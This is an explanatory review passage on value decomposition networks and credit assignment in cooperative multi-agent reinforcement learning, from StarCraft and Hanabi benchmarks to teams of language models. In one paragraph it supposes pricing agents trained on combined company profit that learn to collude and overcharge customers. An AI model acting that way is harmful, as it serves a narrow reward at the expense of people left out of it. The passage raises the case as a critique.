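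Wang and colleagues proved that learning with the full class of IGM functions converges to the optimal values from any starting point. The proof requires data on every joint action and observations that reveal the full state. They also trained VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX on fixed sets of recorded StarCraft games, where agents can't correct their estimates by trying new actions. QTRAN and QPLEX did much better than VDN, although QTRAN's results were weak when agents gathered their own data.

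The convergence proof assumes that each fit finds the best function in the whole class, but neural networks learn by small adjustments. Tao and colleagues show that this can make QPLEX agents settle on one joint action even though a better one exists. The second term in QPLEX depends on which joint action the agents currently prefer, so a poor initial preference can sustain itself.

Their own method runs several rounds of monotonic mixing. In the 3 × 3 game, the first round finds the pair worth 5. The second round replaces each payoff with the amount by which it exceeds 5, or with 0 if it doesn't. Only the best pair still has a positive value, so the agents switch to it. The method did best in the predator task at every penalty level. However, each agent's network needs the whole team's choice from the previous round as input, and a joint value network determines when to stop, so the agents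 must share information while they act, unlike VDN and QMIX agents.

A wider class of functions also doesn't guarantee better results in practice. In the same paper's StarCraft experiments, QMIX was among the best methods in three battles and among the worst in one, while QPLEX was among the best in one and among the worst in three.

### VDN in recent comparisons

Recent studies still use VDN as a baseline. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) tested VDN, QMIX and several other methods on maintenance planning. Four agents each look after one deteriorating component and can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The researchers varied how many working components the system needs, from all four to one. The problem is small enough for a central planner to find a near-optimal solution,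 and they measured losses against that solution.

When the system needed all four components, the decentralised methods cost on average 0.3% more than the reference. When one working component was enough, the average gap rose to 10.3%. These averages are taken across methods, using the best training run of each, so they don't describe VDN alone. Bhustali and colleagues also show, in a one-step version of the problem, that redundancy can lead both additive and monotonic methods to suboptimal choices.

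Redundancy is hard to represent with a sum. Suppose two components have failed, the system needs only one of them, a repair costs 3 and a system failure costs 10. The team pays 10 if neither agent repairs, 3 if one does and 6 if both do. If the agents have tried all four combinations equally often, repairing costs each of them 4.5 on average and doing nothing costs 6.5. Both agents therefore repair, and the team pays 6 when it could have paid 3.

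Other methods also have trouble when agents choose separately. In the climbing game, Bhustali and colleagues found that central learners consistently reached the best payoff of 11, while DCMAC, whose agents see all the information but choose their actions independently, always ended up with 7.

VDN did better on a task that more closely resembles a sum. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) compared up to nine methods on a game in which three to nine agents divide up tasks scattered over a map. If several agents pick the same task, the closest one gets it and the others lose a turn. Across nine settings with five training runs each, VDN's return was the best or not significantly different from the best in six. The count was five for QMIX, three for independent Q-learners and eight for MAPPO, which trains each agent's policy with the help of a central value network.

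With only five runs, a test can easily miss a real difference, so these counts don't show that VDN equals the best method. With 100 tasks, independent Q-learners had a higher average return than VDN, but the margins of error were wide enough to cover the gap. The researchers also tuned the methods differently, searching over two settings for VDN and QMIX but using a standard configuration for MAPPO.

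Cardei and colleagues also measured how often agents got in each other's way. With nine agents, an average of 0.36 agents lost a turn at each decision point under VDN, compared with 0.62 under independent Q-learning and 0.17 under MAA2C, another method with a central value network. MAA2C's return was only 2% higher than VDN's, so return alone did not reflect most of the difference in coordination.

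## What the method shows about agents that cooperate

VDN agents cooperate under favourable conditions. They all receive the same reward, train together, and then act alongside the teammates they trained with. The team reward must also measure what the designers want. Sunehag and colleagues mention self-driving vehicles, traffic signals and factories as possible applications, but some of these conditions could easily fail there. For example, two cars from different manufacturers serve different owners and may meet for the first time at a junction.

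### Agents with separate rewards

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (February 2017), four months before the VDN preprint, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues put two independent learners in the same kind of grid world but gave each its own reward. Graepel is the last author of this paper too, and three of his co-authors also worked on VDN.

In a game called Gathering, agents collect apples worth one point each, which grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Removing a rival earns no points, but it leaves all the apples to the agent that fired. After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer.

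In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the distance was greater. Some met up first and then hunted as a pair. In other cases, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it.

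Leibo and colleagues then checked whether these games really set individual interests against collective ones. They took cooperative and uncooperative policies from different training conditions, paired them in every combination and recorded the average rewards. In Gathering, most of the conditions that produced a social dilemma gave a prisoner's dilemma, which has payoffs like these (agent 1's reward comes first):

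| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose instead that both receive the sum of the two rewards. The team then earns 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each agent's cooperation adds 2, so a sum of per-agent values can represent the payoffs exactly, and VDN agents would learn to cooperate. Sharing the reward has already removed the conflict, and VDN only has to learn how much each agent contributed. Its success in Switch or Fetch is therefore evidence about coordination between agents that share a reward, but it doesn't show that agents with conflicting rewards would learn to cooperate.

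Leibo and colleagues found that the larger of two network sizes led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. They attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, defecting means hitting a moving rival with a beam, which is harder than picking apples. In Wolfpack, cooperating means hunting as a pair, which is harder than hunting alone. In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more.

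### Graepel's work on cooperative AI

Graepel later co-authored *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) and a 2021 comment in *Nature* on the same subject. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes common interest, conflicting interest and mixed motives, where interests partly align and partly conflict. VDN's tasks involve pure common interest, and Gathering and Wolfpack involve mixed motives. A keyword search of multi-agent research suggested the field leaned towards games of conflicting interest, and the paper recommends more work on the other two kinds.

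*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts less weight on common interest, calling the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case" and noting that real relationships almost always involve some conflict. Lazy agents and the climbing game show that a common interest can still be hard to act on. But a method that solves those problems cannot settle a disagreement about goals, because its agents all share the same goal.

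A shared goal can also harm people outside the team. Suppose two companies let software agents set their prices and train them on the companies' combined profit. The profit is 10 if both agents charge a high price, 7 if one does and 4 if neither does. VDN would correctly credit each agent with 3 for keeping its price high, and the agents would learn to collude. Customers would pay more, but the team reward doesn't include their loss, so better credit assignment would only help the agents learn to collude faster.

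The same applies to any team reward that leaves out something important. VDN spares designers from writing a separate reward for each agent, which Sunehag and colleagues describe as difficult even for a single agent, but it still takes the team reward as given.

In October 2025 Graepel became a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research in this field. The Foundation's announcement, Norman and Hammond (2025), *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, describes him as seeing cooperative social skills among artificial agents as fundamental, but doesn't quote him. It adds that he had recently returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team working on "post-AGI futures", meaning the period after AI reaches roughly human-level general ability. Before that he was at Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells. During his earlier time at DeepMind he contributed to AlphaGo,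 the program that mastered the board game Go.

Graepel is a Distinguished Researcher in AGI Futures at Google DeepMind, according to an undated biography from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, where he is a governor. He studied physics in Hamburg and London, took a doctorate in machine learning in Berlin and led research teams at Microsoft before he first joined DeepMind. He also holds a part-time chair in machine learning at University College London.

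### Unfamiliar teammates

Agents that train together can settle on habits that work only with each other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Two agents that train together can agree on any of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time, but another pair may have agreed on a different lever. If agents from different pairs meet, they match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Strangers do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Hu and colleagues name VDN as an example of a method that would never choose that lever.

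They tested the problem on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and rely on a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The agents used a method called SAD, from Hu and Foerster (2019), *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. SAD adds up per-agent values, as VDN does. During training, it also tells each agent which action its teammate considers best, even when the teammate explores by taking a different one.

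Hu and colleagues trained 12 models for each version of the method, using four network designs and three random starting points. They then paired each model with itself and with the others:

| Version | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

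Plain SAD agents played almost perfectly with their own partners but were almost useless with others. In one pairing, an agent used a particular colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play its second card.

Other-play makes such private codes harder to learn. In each training game, every agent sees its own random relabelling of the colours, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working. Card prediction, in which an agent learns to predict whether its own cards are playable, also helps by encouraging it to act on what the hints literally reveal.

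These agents used VDN, but the results don't show that the sum caused the failure. Hu and Foerster had compared otherwise identical agents with and without the sum, playing with their training partners. The sum raised the average score from 23.77 to 23.83 with two players and from 21.99 to 23.03 with four. Neither study made the same comparison with strangers. The lever game suggests that joint training is enough to cause the problem, since maximising the score with a known partner doesn't penalise an arbitrary code.

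The size of the drop also varies. One agent from the 2019 work scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with partners that differed only in their random starting point. Hu and colleagues had picked it because it did well with other agents, so its score can't be fairly compared with the average of 2.52. Even with this agent, twenty members of a board game club averaged only 9.15 points, compared with 15.75 with the best other-play agent. They lost all their lives in 85% of games with it and 45% with the other-play agent.

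Larger teams add to the difficulty. In three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners but 17.36 when all three came from separate training runs, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Other-play also requires the designer to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) describes an alternative that doesn't need this knowledge. The method gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices random during training. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting without neural networks, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same joint policy. Agents from separate runs then do as well together as agents trained together, although the shared policy may not be the best one. In Hanabi, the method set a new record for agents from separate training runs.

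Most of these tests pair agents that run the same code, whereas agents that meet as strangers in practice would come from different developers. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied the details of the code in 22 versions of other-play for a game called Yokai and kept the 11 that played well with their own partners. Agents scored 4.89 on average with separately trained partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The result is encouraging for other-play, but it may not hold for methods like VDN because the agents did not use Q-learning.

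Language models may cooperate with unfamiliar partners more easily than SAD agents do. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents to play Hanabi. With copies of themselves, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between those averages, with no collapse like SAD's, possibly because both models learned shared conventions from text written by people rather than developing them with a training partner. The evidence is preliminary, and both averages are far below the scores of SAD agents with their own partners.

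### Credit in teams of language models

A team of language models often receives one reward for its final answer. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, study a pair in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. If the Thinker's reasoning is wrong but the Solver ignores it and answers correctly, a shared reward reinforces the wrong reasoning along with the correct answer. The Thinker's reward is spurious in the same way as the point for turning left in an empty corridor.

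VDN doesn't transfer easily to such a team. Its networks output a value for every possible action, but here an action is a whole message. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token messages. Li and colleagues also say that additive and monotonic assumptions are hard to justify for language, because a message's effect depends heavily on context. For example, a brief plan might help a Solver that checks every step but mislead one that follows it literally.

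Their own method, CCPO, adapts the difference reward by crediting the Thinker with the team's reward minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points across four base models. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45% on a set of competition problems. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

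Removing the Thinker measures the value of having a Thinker at all. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the value of one message compared with another, using a method called C3. A program goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, has the agent write several alternatives and lets the rest of the team continue from each one. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other messages. If one of two plans leads to a correct answer in three runs out of four and the other in one out of four, their credits are +0.5 and −0.5.

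For a team that communicates only in text, a complete record of the text can replace the simulator that difference rewards usually need. The record must include everything that affects later agents, such as tool results and memory contents. Restoring the text doesn't undo changes an agent has made outside the record, such as to a live website.

Chen and colleagues tested the credits by ranking alternative messages in a two-agent team and comparing the rankings with a reference based on 16 new runs per message. C3, which used four runs per message, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two such references correlated with each other at only 0.73, so C3 had little room to improve. A learned critic, a network trained on the same data to predict the value of each message, reached 0.29. Predicting credit was also much less accurate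 than measuring it in the wildfire task, where COMA made the predictions.

Better credit also improved training. Two-agent teams trained with C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500 over five runs, 8.28 points more than teams trained with MAGRPO, which gives every agent the same score. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, both methods reached 93.4%.

These gains may not extend to long chains of agents. When Chen and colleagues split the runs for each opening message in half, the two resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in the two-agent team but only 0.01 in a chain of ten. This was mainly because the first message in the long chain had little effect on the final reward, which left hardly any difference to measure.

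*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to VDN by fitting a sum to the rewards of language-model teams. Because there are countless possible messages, it sorts each agent's messages into a few groups, for example by which answer to a multiple-choice question the agent supports. A regression then estimates how much each agent's choice of group adds to the team reward. An agent's credit also includes its influence on later agents, which the method estimates by having those agents write new continuations. The fitted sum scores these continuations, so they need no further reward evaluations.

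COSAC uses the sum only to assign credit, whereas VDN also uses it to choose actions. In COSAC's basic version, each term depends only on the agent's own choice for a given task. This is more restrictive than VDN, where an agent's value can also depend on earlier messages because they are part of its history.

In a simulated game where agents act in turn, COSAC performed better relative to a shared reward as the team grew. The shared reward worked slightly better with two agents, but with ten, COSAC's average regret, a measure of reward lost during learning, was 0.102, compared with 0.125 for the shared reward.

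Summing the agents' values made results worse when the payoff depended on a combination of choices. In another game, two agents earn 1 point if their actions are both odd or both even, and lose 1 point otherwise. If they explore evenly, every action has an average payoff of zero, so a sum gives neither agent useful credit. Regret was 0.144 with the sum and 0.104 with a shared reward. Regret fell to 0.084 when Deshmukh and colleagues added a term for each pair of actions, much as a coordination graph would.

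They also trained teams of four small language models on ten science questions, with a reward for agreeing on the correct answer. Averaged over training, the reward was 0.721 with COSAC, 0.663 with a shared reward and 0.564 with C3. In a programming task, a version with pairwise terms cut regret by 61% compared with a shared reward. But one problem accounted for 81% of the gain in average reward, and in 22 of 30 paired runs both methods ended with the same reward.

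C3 did better than a shared reward in Chen and colleagues' experiments and worse in these. The models, tasks, team sizes and resources needed for the extra runs all differ. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that C3 needs a new reward evaluation for every continuation, which leaves fewer training updates when evaluations are limited. A program can check a mathematical answer with very little computation, so measuring credit directly is practical there. If each evaluation needs a robot trial or another large model to score the result, a fitted sum may be better, provided that the agents' contributions are nearly additive.
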